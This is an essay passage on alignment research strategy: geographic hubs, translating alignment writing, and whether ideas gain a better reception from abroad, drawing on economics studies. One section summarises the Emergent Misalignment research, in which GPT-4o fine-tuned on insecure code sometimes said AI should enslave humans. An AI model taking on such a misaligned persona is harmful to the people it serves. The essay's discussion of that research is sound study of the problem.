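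*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) provides a second case. It identified 112 star scientists who died early and unexpectedly and followed their coauthors, whose quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5% to 8% on average and didn't recover. Coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's lost the most, while physical closeness mattered much less. The paper describes the affected group as an "invisible college" held together by a scientific field.

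A star's death ends contact with both nearby and distant collaborators. The study therefore measures what collaborators lose when a star dies, and doesn't measure what they would have lost if the star had moved from Boston to Seattle. It does show that distant collaborators had been getting something valuable from the relationship, since they also lost something when the star died.

### How the findings fit together

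Much of the conflict between these studies disappears if we consider whether the researchers already knew each other. Being nearby helps researchers find each other, and working on shared topics keeps them useful to each other afterwards. The laboratories in Catalini's study gained from sharing a building when they had no other easy way to meet, and they lost no collaborations when they moved apart again. In the study of star scientists' deaths, the collaborators all knew their star already, so it makes sense that distance made little difference. The professors in Waldinger's study had mostly built their networks by 1933, while the doctoral students were still building theirs.

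The studies also measure different things. A researcher can publish as many papers per year in Osaka as in Berkeley and still have a smaller role in choosing their topics. Lin and colleagues' measure would capture that difference, but Waldinger's would not.

If this is right, researchers often don't need to live in a hub permanently. A newcomer to alignment would gain a lot from a year in Berkeley or London, and could then go home and keep most of the collaborators she had found. A senior researcher with a strong network could work from nearly anywhere and might visit for a few weeks a year. This is closer to the model of fellowships such as MATS, which bring newcomers to a hub for some months, than to the advice that everyone should move permanently. Long projects that need daily discussion are an exception, because distance still makes them harder to carry out.

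When a star academic moves away, patents from the old location cite the star's articles less often, which suggests that firms rely more than academics do on face-to-face contact to pick up research. Alignment research aimed at developers also has to get from researchers to firms. An engineer at a developer with a release in three weeks may only use a result if the person who found it is around to explain it, whereas a professor can follow a colleague's papers from anywhere. None of the studies includes a case of a company changing a product because of outside research, so how much this matters for alignment is a guess.

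### How one result reached OpenAI

Still, research from outside does reach developers. In February 2025 Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues released *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding answers that contained undisclosed security holes. These were the only bad examples they gave it. When they asked the model about unrelated matters, its answers sometimes included dangerous advice or statements that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when they changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. So the bad code alone didn't cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

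The paper's eight authors were dispersed. One was independent, and the others listed affiliations with Truthful AI (a research non-profit in Berkeley), University College London, the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, Warsaw University of Technology, the University of Toronto, AISI and the University of California, Berkeley. None listed a frontier developer. They also didn't need private access to a model from OpenAI, because OpenAI sold the public a service for training GPT-4o on their own examples.

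Four months later OpenAI published a follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues. It credits the earlier team with the discovery and shows the same effect under more conditions, including in models that had not gone through safety training. The OpenAI researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after the training that caused the effect. They found a "toxic persona" feature that largely controlled the effect and could be used to predict which models would show it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the effect.

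In the two papers, outsiders could find the problem with a paid account, but explaining it in GPT-4o took access to the model's internals and to versions without safety training, neither of which OpenAI gives to customers. A funder could conclude that behavioural experiments on public models are worth funding in Warsaw or Toronto, but that studies of a closed model's internals mostly have to happen at the company or with its permission. Open-weight models loosen that limit, since anyone can examine their internals.

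But this is one case, and it stands out because developers took notice of the result. Nobody has counted the outside results that developers ignored. Two of the affiliations were also in Berkeley, so the example shows that a team can work across several countries, but it is much weaker evidence about a group with no link to a hub.

### The case for more hubs

The field's physical centres are shared offices. Constellation in Berkeley, Mox in San Francisco and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) each put people from different organisations in the same building, an arrangement that Catalini's results support. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes similar offices in more cities, and lists Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal as places with many technology workers and no hub.

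Its main argument is about people in the middle of their careers. A 23-year-old graduate can easily move to Berkeley. A 42-year-old engineer in Seattle may have a mortgage, children at school and a partner with a job, and may stay out of AI safety for that reason, however convinced she is. Her choice is between a hub in Seattle and no hub, so it doesn't matter much that Berkeley's is better. The same is true of people who could found an organisation but can't move.

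The post concedes that setting up a good hub takes a lot of time from people who have other valuable things to do. It also costs money. A local field struggles to grow without an office, but an office makes little sense without people to use it.

A small office could produce far fewer new collaborations than a large one because it contains far fewer pairs of people. Ten people form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If Catalini's rates applied to individuals, sharing an office would raise each pair's yearly chance of collaborating from 0.4% to 1.4%. That would add about one collaboration every two years in the small office and about 50 a year in the large one. The real gap is smaller, because the rates must be higher among people who all work on alignment and nobody can keep up with 99 collaborators. Even so, the case for an office of ten has to rest mainly on bringing in people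 who would otherwise not work in the field, because few collaborations will come from chance meetings there.

Some organisers want to solve the chicken-and-egg problem by sending experienced founders to a new city for three to six months to set up a hub with a local partner, who then owns it. Outsiders helped start the hubs in Singapore and Lisbon, and the Lisbon founder found that interested people were already there but had nowhere to go. Sceptics reply that a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, and that advising local founders remotely would work just as well.

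A new hub may also lose its best people to established ones. The organisers of these projects expect some of this. Events can also relocate, as one safety conference did when it moved from Tokyo to Oxford. A graduate who leaves Lisbon for a job at Google DeepMind is a success if the funder wanted to find talent, but not if it wanted someone in Lisbon who could advise the Portuguese government. The worst outcome is for a hub to lose each organiser just as they become good at the job.

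### Closeness and independence

The post's remaining argument is that researchers concentrated in a few places will think alike. Catalini's data give this some support. Laboratories that came to share a building grew more similar in the topics they studied and the papers they cited, even excluding their joint work, and laboratories that were separated grew less similar. He opens with the economist Robert Solow, who had planned a career in statistics until conversations with Paul Samuelson, who had a nearby office, drew him into economics. That influence was good for economics, but it is less clearly good if an alignment researcher's neighbours work at the company whose safety claims she is supposed to check.

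Working near a developer can also discourage researchers from criticizing it. A researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to go easy on the company, and if she lives in Berkeley, her friends or partner may work there. These ties can influence her even if she acts in good faith. An embedded evaluator is in a harder position, because the host company controls what she sees and can make her work unpleasant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces a similar problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and it limits how long each may stay at one site, partly to keep them objective.

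Distance doesn't guarantee independence either. A group in Toronto that depends on a developer's grants and free computing has much the same reason to soften its criticism as a group near the developer's offices. A company can also easily ignore an independent critic who knows little about how it works. The terms of access probably matter more than location: who pays the evaluators, who can remove them, and whether they may publish a finding that the company dislikes. A funder can pay the evaluators' salaries itself, and can support people in other cities to critique what the evaluators publish.

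## Natural experiments on language barriers and the dispute over translation

Language as well as distance separates a researcher in Osaka from one in Berkeley. Language may hinder the Osaka researcher very little if she reads English easily, but a Japanese official or first-year student may never come across the arguments for alignment. It is hard to measure how much language slows the spread of ideas, because countries that speak different languages also differ in many other ways, so economists have looked for moments when a barrier between countries suddenly rose or fell.

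### Scientists cut off by the First World War

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied what happened when scientists in the Allied countries and those in Germany and its wartime partners lost access to each other's work. They measured delivery delays using the arrival stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each journal issue. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the First World War, about 500 in 1917, and still about 100 in the early 1920s. After the war, Allied scientists also organised a boycott that kept Germans out of many international conferences until 1926. Germany sent 70 delegates to the mathematicians' congress of 1912 and none to those of 1920 and 1924.

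The economists then counted the references in about 35,000 papers to research from the previous five years. After 1914, the share of references to the enemy side's research fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share to home research. They describe this as a decline of about 85%, but the enemy share itself fell by less. When an American replaces a German reference with an American one, the enemy share falls and the home share rises, and the relative measure counts both changes. Since the shares add up to one, the paper's estimates imply that the enemy share fell by about 12 points, or just under half.

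Scientists kept citing the enemy's prewar papers, so they probably left out the newer ones because they hadn't seen them, not because they refused to cite the enemy's work.

Scientists' output fell too. Iaria and colleagues compared scientists in fields that had relied on the other side's best research with those in fields that had relied on research from home. For example, American biochemists had relied heavily on German research, and American biologists much less. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Reliance on the top 1% of research did at least twice as much harm as reliance on the top 3%. Scientists who had been more productive than the median before the war also lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest, partly because they had been producing more to begin with.

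The war caused this by cutting off access to the journals and the chance to meet. Language was not the cause, because American biochemists were already reading and citing the journals in German in 1913. The 30% is therefore a poor estimate of what Japan loses from having most alignment papers in English, since anyone in Tokyo can open those papers on the day they appear. The study is more useful as evidence about which papers matter. If most of the harm comes from missing a small number of excellent results, a translator who picks the right twenty papers may do nearly as much good as one who translates two thousand.

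### Japanese patents in English

A change in American patent law isolates the effect of language much better. Before the change, when a Japanese company applied for a patent in both Japan and the United States, its Japanese application became public fairly soon, but the American patent office kept the English version secret until it granted the patent, which could take years. Under a law that took effect in 2000, the office began to publish applications before deciding on them. American inventors could then read about the same inventions in English much earlier. Inventors in Japan could already read about them in Japanese, so they serve as the comparison group.

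*Language Barriers and the Speed of Knowledge Diffusion* examined 2,770 citations of Japanese inventions by inventors in the US. It estimates that language accounted for almost half of the extra time that Japanese inventions took to reach American inventors. Only companies with small research budgets or little business in Japan sped up significantly, presumably because the others had already been paying for translations.

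The gain was also larger for better inventions, even though companies had the most reason to translate those early. *Language Barriers and the Speed of Knowledge Diffusion* points out that it is difficult to judge a patent's quality without a translation, so companies couldn't pick out the ones worth paying for. A professor in Tokyo who reads little English likewise can't commission translations of the ten best alignment papers, because she doesn't know which they are.

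Half of a delay is a lot in a field that moves as fast as AI. But a sample of citations can't include an invention that American inventors never noticed, so we can learn little from the estimate about ideas that never cross the language barrier.

### Books after communism

The end of communism in Eastern Europe removed a barrier to translation and let readers choose for themselves. In *Book Translations as Idea Flows*, Abramitzky and Sin (2014) used data on 800,000 translations to compare the change in formerly communist countries with the change elsewhere. Translations from Western languages into those of the communist countries increased by a factor of four and quickly reached Western levels. This convergence was stronger in the applied and social sciences than in other fields. Translations between communist countries' languages fell by two thirds.

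The political system was the main reason many Western books had been kept out of communist countries. Polish was no closer to English in 1995 than in 1985, yet publishers soon found translators once that system was gone. Translations between the languages of communist countries fell, which suggests that officials had been supporting many books that readers didn't much want.

Both findings complicate the case for funding translations of alignment books. If Japanese readers wanted these books, a Japanese publisher would probably already have an incentive to translate them. If they don't, the funder may end up paying for translations that few people read. Still, demand can be low because few people have heard of a subject, and counts of translated books don't measure what readers did with them.

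### The Soviet book behind stealth aircraft

Sometimes a single translation matters a great deal. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how waves scatter off objects with edges. The standard method at the time, physical optics, treats each bit of a surface as part of an endless flat sheet, so it is inaccurate near edges. Ufimtsev's *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962) added a correction for the disturbance near the edge and checked the results against exact theory and experiments. The book was for physicists, radio engineers and advanced students, and the Soviet authorities let him publish it openly.

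The US Air Force had the book translated about nine years later. Denys Overholser, an engineer at the American aircraft company Lockheed, read Ufimtsev's work and realised he could use its mathematics to calculate how an aircraft reflects radar, according to Encyclopedia.pub. This helped Lockheed design the F-117, the first true stealth aircraft. IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* credits the translation with making the theory widely known in the West.

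The Ufimtsev case shows that a country can publish an important idea without seeing its use, and that a reader abroad can then find one. Overholser was already trying to solve the problem that the book helped with. The case doesn't show that translations are often useful, because people remember Ufimtsev for the F-117 and forget the Soviet monographs that the Air Force translated and no engineer used. The translation was also into English, whereas people in AI safety mostly discuss translating out of it.

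### Ben Todd's case against rushing

Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in 2018 that most efforts to translate effective altruism into other languages should wait. He had spent part of the previous year researching the movement's prospects in China, which made him very cautious about translating materials into Chinese or promoting them widely there.

He was most worried about lock-in, because articles stay online for years and first impressions are hard to change. For example, 80,000 Hours became known in its early years for "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The organisation later repeatedly said that this usually wasn't the best option, but many people still thought it was the main message. In China, a bad start could also lead the government to censor the movement.

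Todd also thought that translators would lose important nuances. In the first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, the word for altruism implied a lot of self-sacrifice. The whole phrase sounded foreign and like a political ideology, which the government might dislike. One translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by a single character from 生化危机, the name of a computer game. Even a perfect translation could have examples that don't suit Chinese readers. English texts often quote the philosopher Peter Singer and recommend charities that work in Africa. Todd suggested that a Chinese text might do better to quote Mozi, who wrote about universal concern around 400 BC. He also pointed out that giving to other countries was much rarer in China.

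He also worried that the English texts were out of date. *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction to effective altruism, concentrates on charity and global health, while Todd and his colleagues had come to care more about careers, policy and catastrophic risks. A translation of the book would have given Chinese readers a version of effective altruism that the movement's leaders had moved away from.

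Finally, Todd argued that mass outreach is a poor way to spread complicated ideas in any language. A very committed person might put in ten times as much effort as a casual supporter and use it ten times as effectively, and so have a hundred times the impact. Finding one such person would then be better than making dozens of people vaguely aware of the ideas. But this conclusion depends heavily on the two multipliers, which he offered only as an illustration. If both were three, the committed person would have nine times the impact, and an article that won over fifty casual supporters would do more good than finding one committed person.

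Todd wanted people to build a local movement from scratch instead of translating. He asked what William MacAskill, who wrote *Doing Good Better*, would have written if he were Chinese. People who knew both the local culture and effective altruism would start with friends and friends of friends, and hold small events. Once the group had around 100 people, they would write materials, test them on its members, and only then publish, preferably books and podcasts rather than short articles.

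Without published materials, a small group may struggle to find anyone to recruit. Todd replied that, in a survey of the movement, personal referral was the most common way people joined and the media played a fairly small role. This evidence is weaker than it looks because most of those people joined where English articles and books were already available, and the friends who referred them may have found the movement by reading. Todd accepted that the media might have helped with some of the referrals.

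Todd later became more favourable to expanding into other languages. He thought he might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures, and that he should have stressed the importance of reaching new languages. He also thought the movement was in a better position to expand and might already have reached the people in English-speaking countries who were easiest to reach. His advice on how to expand hardly changed. He recommended building a capable team of native speakers and then investing heavily in it, and gave the Tianxia Fellowship in China as a good example.

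### Which arguments apply to alignment

In the 2023 discussion about Japan, one participant quoted Todd's post and said its arguments apply just as strongly to the way effective altruists present AI safety. That seems right for general arguments about why AI could be dangerous, but much less so for technical research.

A clumsy translation of *Emergent Misalignment* would confuse a Japanese engineer for a few hours at worst, because she can rerun its experiment with GPT-4o and insecure code and see how often the model gives malicious answers. Much of the vocabulary is also settled. Chinese researchers already call alignment 对齐, an ordinary word for lining things up that doesn't sound like an ideology.

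The nuances matter more when someone explains why an obvious solution might fail. Suppose a reader first thinks that people could just switch off a dangerous AI. The English reply is a chain of claims about what a system with goals would do to prevent this, and each step depends on words like "goal" and "want", which people easily misunderstand. Many native English speakers miss these points too. A translator who gets them slightly wrong could convince a Japanese professor that the whole field rests on science fiction.

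Lock-in is a serious risk with general audiences, but the case for waiting has weakened. Todd could assume that hardly anyone else would explain his movement in Chinese if it said nothing, but journalists already explain AI risk in other languages. *The New York Times*, for example, translated into Spanish its coverage of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes extremely powerful within a few years. If an organiser waits five years to find the ideal Spanish wording, readers will already have a first impression from journalists. In a language where newspapers already cover the subject, careful people should probably start explaining it soon, though still to small audiences at first.

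Out-of-date texts are a bigger problem for alignment than for effective altruism. A 2014 book about superintelligent AI can't cover how companies train and test today's language models, and a publisher may need a year or two to bring out a translation of even a new book. Machine translation helps a lot because readers can translate a web page as soon as it is updated.

Todd's objection to mass outreach depends on what the outreach is for. A newspaper article is of little use for recruiting ten researchers in Osaka, but getting voters to put pressure on their government does require reaching many people. This pressure works best where the government can influence the developers. One advocate of translation conceded that the Lithuanian public can't put pressure on the politicians who could slow AI development.

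### The proposal to machine-translate everything

That advocate was a LessWrong user who asked in 2025 why nobody was using AI to translate the most valuable alignment articles. He had tried Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models. Its translations were too literal and occasionally left out a word, but better instructions mostly fixed this. A Dutch-speaking colleague was satisfied with the results. The user thought there was a 45% chance that this was a good idea nobody was pursuing, and a 35% chance that people were pursuing it without his knowledge.

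Someone who replied to him suggested a newsletter in many languages and a forum where everyone could read and write in their own. The same person made the best argument for translation, which is that people who don't read English mostly depend on local journalists and academics to tell them which foreign ideas to take seriously. If those journalists and academics ignore alignment, their readers may never hear of it. A good translation would let a curious student in Jakarta read about alignment and decide for herself.

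Dutch is an easy test, though, because it is close to English. Other users proposed harder ones, such as having one bilingual person read the English and another read the translation, then asking them to discuss the text. An even better test would use readers who know no English and don't know that the text is a translation, since they can't use English to guess what a strange sentence means. Nobody in the discussion reported doing this for Japanese or Arabic.

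The two Tokyo organisers who pointed out that browsers already translate English pages were answering a similar proposal in 2023. One added that acting on it for Japanese readers could even be counterproductive, because it would show how little the foreigners were willing to invest in Japan. He thought more human translations might help. The other wanted writing on why British and American views matter in Japan, and suspected that people from those countries don't see why anyone would need to ask.

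These opinions come from two people who were already involved in AI safety and wrote fluent English, not from a survey of Japanese readers. They also leave out one advantage of publishing translations. A browser can only translate a page the reader has already opened, and someone who searches in Japanese may never see the English one. The patent study found a large effect from putting English versions where American inventors would come across them, even though a company could always have paid for a translation.

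But inventors search for patents because their work requires it. *Patents and knowledge diffusion* (2020), which studies the same change in the law, finds that earlier publication did not change the geographic concentration of citations, though citations became somewhat more concentrated within fields of technology. It concludes that knowledge spread faster only where inventors and companies were already paying attention and able to absorb it. If alignment works the same way, published translations will help a Japanese machine-learning student who is already curious about deceptive models but do very little for an official who has never thought about the subject.

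### What a funder should pay for

Cheap machine translation has removed most of the reason to pay people to translate large numbers of articles. At 10 cents a word, a professional would charge $100,000 to translate a million words, or roughly 200 long articles. A language model can now draft those translations for a tiny fraction of that. The funder could use the rest to hire a bilingual researcher for a year to choose the twenty most important articles, correct the drafts, decide how to translate difficult terms and answer readers' questions.

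Choosing texts is probably the most valuable of these tasks. Iaria and colleagues remark that journals are now so easy to get that the main difficulty is working out which of the millions of papers published each year are at the frontier. A complete machine translation of LessWrong would make this harder for a newcomer, who would face thousands of posts in Japanese without knowing where to begin.

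The same researcher could also write articles that translation can't supply. A Japanese official may want to know what an AI failure would mean for a hospital in Nagoya, or what Tokyo could do about a model trained in California. Only someone who knows the country well can answer these questions or judge whether to open with an abstract argument or a concrete case. The official also can't learn from a translated safety paper whether a model that behaves well in English does so in Japanese, which somebody has to test.

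Few people know both alignment and the local culture. Machine translation lets them spend less time on routine translation, but it doesn't increase their number. A funder should therefore find the person before funding the project. Having a good candidate in Osaka and none in Jakarta is a better reason to start in Japan than the number of untranslated articles in Japanese or Indonesian.

Translation into English deserves some of the money too. It costs about as little, and researchers at frontier developers are unlikely to look for alignment papers in Japanese. A funder could pay someone to read the Japanese literature each month and send the two or three most useful papers to engineers working on the same problems. The literature may contain nothing they need, but finding out would cost one part-time salary.

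## Whether ideas return from abroad to a better reception

In 2023, a commenter told Kadoi that people listen more openly to strange ideas from another culture, and hoped that American engineers would take alignment papers more seriously for being Japanese. Sending Japanese papers to those engineers would be more useful if they did.

Four things have to happen for this reimport argument to work. Researchers abroad have to adopt an idea that most people at home ignore. They have to add to it, not just endorse it. The developed version has to reach people at home who can use it, such as engineers at frontier developers. And those people have to be more receptive to it because it came from abroad.

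This argument for funding research abroad depends on ideas being better received because they are foreign. Otherwise, it is an ordinary case for funding good research. If a team in Osaka improves a safety test and Anthropic adopts it because it works, an equally good team in Ohio would have been worth the same money. Researchers have tested whether a foreign label improves an idea's reception in medicine, chemistry and several other fields, but apparently never in alignment.

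### The same abstract from different countries

In 2017 Matthew Harris and colleagues at Imperial College London published an experiment in which 347 clinicians in England rated the same four research abstracts twice, a month apart. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* (Skopec, Issa and colleagues, 2020), a review that Harris co-wrote, reports that the abstracts were about tuberculosis treatment, HIV services for mothers and children, a cholesterol drug, and methadone for drug users. Abstracts attributed to Harvard or to Freiburg in Germany in one round were attributed to Addis Ababa in Ethiopia or Mzuzu in Malawi in the other. *Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries* (Smith, 2017) adds that the clinicians thought they were taking part in a survey on speed reading, and that only three noticed the switch.

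On scales from 0 to 100, the clinicians rated an abstract 4.5 points more relevant when it came from a rich country, and were 3 points more likely to recommend it to a colleague. They rated the strength of its evidence 1.35 points higher, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Smith puts the gap in relevance and recommendation at around 25%, but according to Reuters Health's *Physicians may be biased against research from poor nations*, that figure is for the abstract about the cholesterol drug, which had the largest gap.

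The effects are small, and some of the difference in relevance could be reasonable. A doctor in Leeds might think patients in a Malawian trial differ from her own. Walter Kukull, an American epidemiologist, told Reuters Health that the clinicians may have doubted whether researchers in poor countries had the resources to do the work, which he saw as a judgement about trust. He also thought the gap might have been smaller if the clinicians had read full papers.

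An experiment on GPT-4o should give the same result in Nairobi as in Boston, so readers have less reason to think it irrelevant because it was done abroad. But an official in Washington could fairly doubt that a policy designed for Brazil would suit the US.

We can infer little about Japan from the experiment, because the foreign countries in it were either very poor or had a famous university. Two of the researchers also ran a test, which Smith describes, of how quickly 321 health professionals and researchers paired countries with words like "credible" and "worthless". About four fifths at least slightly associated good research with rich countries, a group that included Japan. A Japanese label therefore probably hurts a paper less than an Ethiopian one, though it isn't necessarily better than an American one.

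*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing a foreign label by itself. In it, 4,147 scientists in six fields each rated an abstract from their own field. Its author worked at a high-status American university, a lower-status American university, or a lower-status university in another country. Comparing the two lower-status universities shows the effect of changing the country while keeping status roughly the same.

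Where a paper came from hardly affected its scores, which ran from 4 to 20. The 99% confidence intervals rule out average differences of more than about 0.3 points. Within individual fields, 2 of 36 comparisons were statistically significant, about what chance would produce. In one of the two, public health researchers were less interested in opening the full paper if it came from abroad.

The closest of these experiments to alignment took place at a computer science conference in 2017. Skopec and colleagues report that two reviewers of each paper could see who had written it and two could not. Among reviewers who could see the names, papers from top universities had about 1.6 times the odds of a good review that their quality would predict. For American papers the figure was 1.01, so being American made no detectable difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate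 one. An alignment paper from the University of Tokyo might therefore benefit more from the university's reputation than from Japan's.

Nielsen and colleagues summarise an older comparison of 13,000 abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association's annual meeting between 2000 and 2004. American abstracts gained more than foreign ones when reviewers could see where the authors worked.

None of these experiments found that being foreign helps. But they all used ordinary research, and the reimport argument is about ideas that people at home find strange. A cardiologist doesn't risk looking foolish by recommending an American trial of a cholesterol drug, but a professor might feel that risk when recommending alignment research, and a foreign author might reduce it. The experiments don't rule this out, but funders have no data to support relying on it.

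### American chemists and Chinese papers

The scientists in Nielsen and colleagues' experiment had to read the abstract they were given. In their normal work they choose what to read, and they could ignore foreign papers without forming an opinion of them. Citations can reveal this neglect, but they are hard to compare across countries because researchers disproportionately cite their compatriots. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) calls this "home bias" and traces research on it to 1985.

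Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants*, studied chemistry, one of China's strongest fields, and looked only at elite chemists outside the US. They matched papers from China with papers from other foreign countries that had appeared in the same journal and year, with similar team sizes, author career stages, and numbers of citations from outside the US, corrected for home bias. Then they collected later papers on closely related topics whose authors all worked in the US, and checked whether each one cited the foreign paper.

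In the resulting 188,753 pairs, the American paper cited the foreign one 3.2% of the time. Chinese papers were about 0.9 percentage points less likely to be cited, a gap equal to 28% of the average rate. The gap showed no clear trend between 2000 and 2018, so a delay while Americans got used to good Chinese chemistry doesn't fully explain it.

American patents showed a similar gap, citing Chinese papers 30% to 42% less often than comparable papers from elsewhere, depending on how closely the study matched chemists on their own patenting. These figures are less certain, because 87% of the elite chemists' papers had no citations from American patents. They still matter for alignment, since many of the people a funder wants to reach work at companies.

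Hostility to Chinese people doesn't explain the gap well. Forty chemists with Chinese names who worked outside mainland China weren't under-cited, and American authors with Chinese names didn't significantly under-cite papers from China. Training in the US reduced the gap by more than half, although that estimate is imprecise. Qiu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that most American chemists don't hear about the papers, because Chinese chemists have less access to their networks. They also cite a contrary result from early in the pandemic, when Chinese preprints about COVID-19 got less attention than American ones of similar quality, and networks didn't seem to be the reason.

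If the network explanation is right, a good idea from China often fails to reach American readers, and when that happens its foreign label cannot help or hurt it. This would fit with the very small differences in ratings among scientists who had to read an abstract. A funder could then do more by paying for a Chinese researcher to spend a year in Berkeley than by relying on her work's foreign origin to interest Americans.

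Japan looks better, since Qiu and colleagues found no significant discount for any of the other leading chemistry countries they checked, including Japan. Swiss and German papers got more American citations than expected. These premiums are given as 74% and 59% in one passage of the paper but described as small in another. All the comparisons were with other foreign papers, so even the Swiss premium doesn't show that a Swiss chemist does better than an equally good one in the United States.

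Outside chemistry, ideas also seem to travel from the US to China more easily than back. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) reports that Chinese AI patents have much stronger citation links to American AI patents than other Chinese patents do. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds that the US has almost no tendency to cite Chinese research, while China's tendency to cite American research is far stronger. Unlike the chemistry study, these comparisons don't hold quality constant, but they suggest that adoption abroad is a poor guide to whether ideas will return.

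### Why managers prefer outsiders

The best evidence for the reimport argument comes from research on companies. *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (Menon and Pfeffer, 2003) followed two American salad-buffet chains, Fresh Choice and Zoopa. While the chains were competitors, Fresh Choice's managers admired Zoopa's staff and copied its menu, restaurant design and training. Fresh Choice bought Zoopa in 1997, which gave its managers full access to Zoopa's knowledge, but they lost interest in most of it and complained about wasted food. All three of Zoopa's general managers left within three months.

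Xerox's own scientists started work on an online document service about three years before its competitors. Executives called it an "ugly baby" and eventually stopped funding it. When Impresse, an outside company, offered a similar service, Xerox sent two managers to consider partnering with the company or buying it.

Menon and Pfeffer also asked 110 business students to imagine two hotel managers with similar results. One had copied a service from another hotel in the same chain, and the other from a competitor. On a scale up to $100, the students gave an average bonus of $57 to the manager who learned from the competitor and $42 to the one who learned from within the chain. They also thought learning from the competitor was more creative.

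Status is part of the explanation. A manager who praises a colleague's idea may help that colleague win the next promotion, whereas copying a competitor makes the manager look alert. *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* (Menon, Thompson and Choi, 2006) found that people pursued an external rival's knowledge more when the rival seemed more threatening. They also expected to lose more status by using an internal rival's knowledge than an external rival's.

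The other part of the explanation is that people see more of the flaws in ideas from their own organization. Xerox's executives had worked with their own scientists for years and knew all the flaws in their project, but had only seen Impresse's demonstration. This effect could help reimported ideas, but if a foreign idea does better because its flaws are harder to see, bad ideas will benefit as much as good ones.

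The larger difficulty is that an outsider doesn't have to be a foreigner. An engineer at OpenAI can already copy a technique from Anthropic, an outside rival, without helping a colleague get promoted, and this would be no easier if the technique had come by way of Tokyo. The effect is more plausible in an American computer science department where one professor has been promoting alignment for years and the others are tired of hearing about it. Even there, a good paper from another American university might be received as well as one from abroad.

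The managers also admired things that looked new to them. But American researchers who dislike alignment research have often heard the arguments for it already, and a Japanese paper that cites LessWrong heavily won't seem to come from another culture.

An idea can get a worse reception when it comes from a foreign adversary. In the 1980s, the psychologist Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for both superpowers to make deep cuts in their nuclear weapons. When people heard that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the US. The share was 80% when they heard it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they heard it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

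A company can copy a rival's technique and keep the benefit for itself, but anyone who accepts a rival's proposal has to wonder what the rival gains. So an American engineer might happily use a Chinese method for testing models, while an American senator would trust a proposed treaty less because it came from Beijing.

### Quality control in Japan

Statistical quality control is the best-known case of an American idea that returned from Japan. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, developed a way for factories to catch problems before they produced many defective parts. Workers measure a few parts at regular intervals and plot the results on a chart with upper and lower limits, usually three standard deviations from the average. If a result falls within the limits, it probably reflects ordinary variation, and adjusting the machine in response would add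 to that variation. Workers investigate results outside the limits, which suggest a particular cause, such as a worn tool.

American weapons factories used these methods widely during the Second World War, but many companies lost interest afterward, when customers were short of goods and would buy nearly anything. In 1950 the American statistician W. Edwards Deming taught the methods to engineers and managers in Japan. Joseph Juran, an American quality consultant, lectured there in 1954 on what managers had to do to make the methods work.

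Japanese companies then changed the idea a good deal. American companies had mostly left quality to specialists, while Japanese companies trained foremen and ordinary workers too. From the early 1960s they organised workers into quality circles, small groups that met to solve problems in their own part of the factory. In June 1980 the American network NBC broadcast *If Japan Can... Why Can't We?*, a documentary that made Deming famous in his own country. Ford soon hired him as a consultant.

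So the idea went abroad, improved there and came back. Menon and Pfeffer cite it as an example of managers ignoring a practice until outsiders embraced it. But the idea was just as foreign in 1965, when few American managers cared about Japanese factories. By 1980, Japanese cars and televisions had taken a large share of the American market, and buyers could tell that they broke down less. That success explains the timing of American managers' interest much better than the idea's foreign label does.

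The Japanese label may have added to the ideas' appeal once the results were obvious. American companies and business writers venerated Japanese management in the 1980s, and some probably copied practices that had little to do with making reliable cars. But they admired it because of the products. The documentary's hero was also an American whom his own country had ignored, so it hardly relied on the ideas seeming foreign.

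Alignment has few results that customers can see in this way. If a Japanese company sold AI agents that mistakenly deleted customers' files a tenth as often as American ones, American companies would lose business and quickly ask how the Japanese company had done it. But a method for controlling AI systems more capable than people can't win customers like this before such systems exist. Ideas that make current products more reliable might return from Japan as quality control did, but arguments about catastrophe would probably have to return some other way.

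Thirty years passed between Deming's 1950 lectures in Japan and the 1980 NBC documentary that made his ideas widely known in the United States. If very capable AI arrives within ten years, an alignment idea that takes that long to return from abroad will be too late.

### Missile defence and Soviet scientists

An argument against missile defence travelled faster. In the early 1960s some American scientists thought such defences would make nuclear war more likely. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 missiles and the US can shoot down 100. If the Soviets fire everything, 900 get through, and the defence is almost useless. But if the US strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, it can shoot down the remaining 100. The Soviets would therefore have a reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis before they lost them.

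American scientists made this argument to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War had met since 1957. The political scientists Emanuel Adler (1992) and Matthew Evangelista (1999) traced how the argument passed through such contacts and became common ground for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

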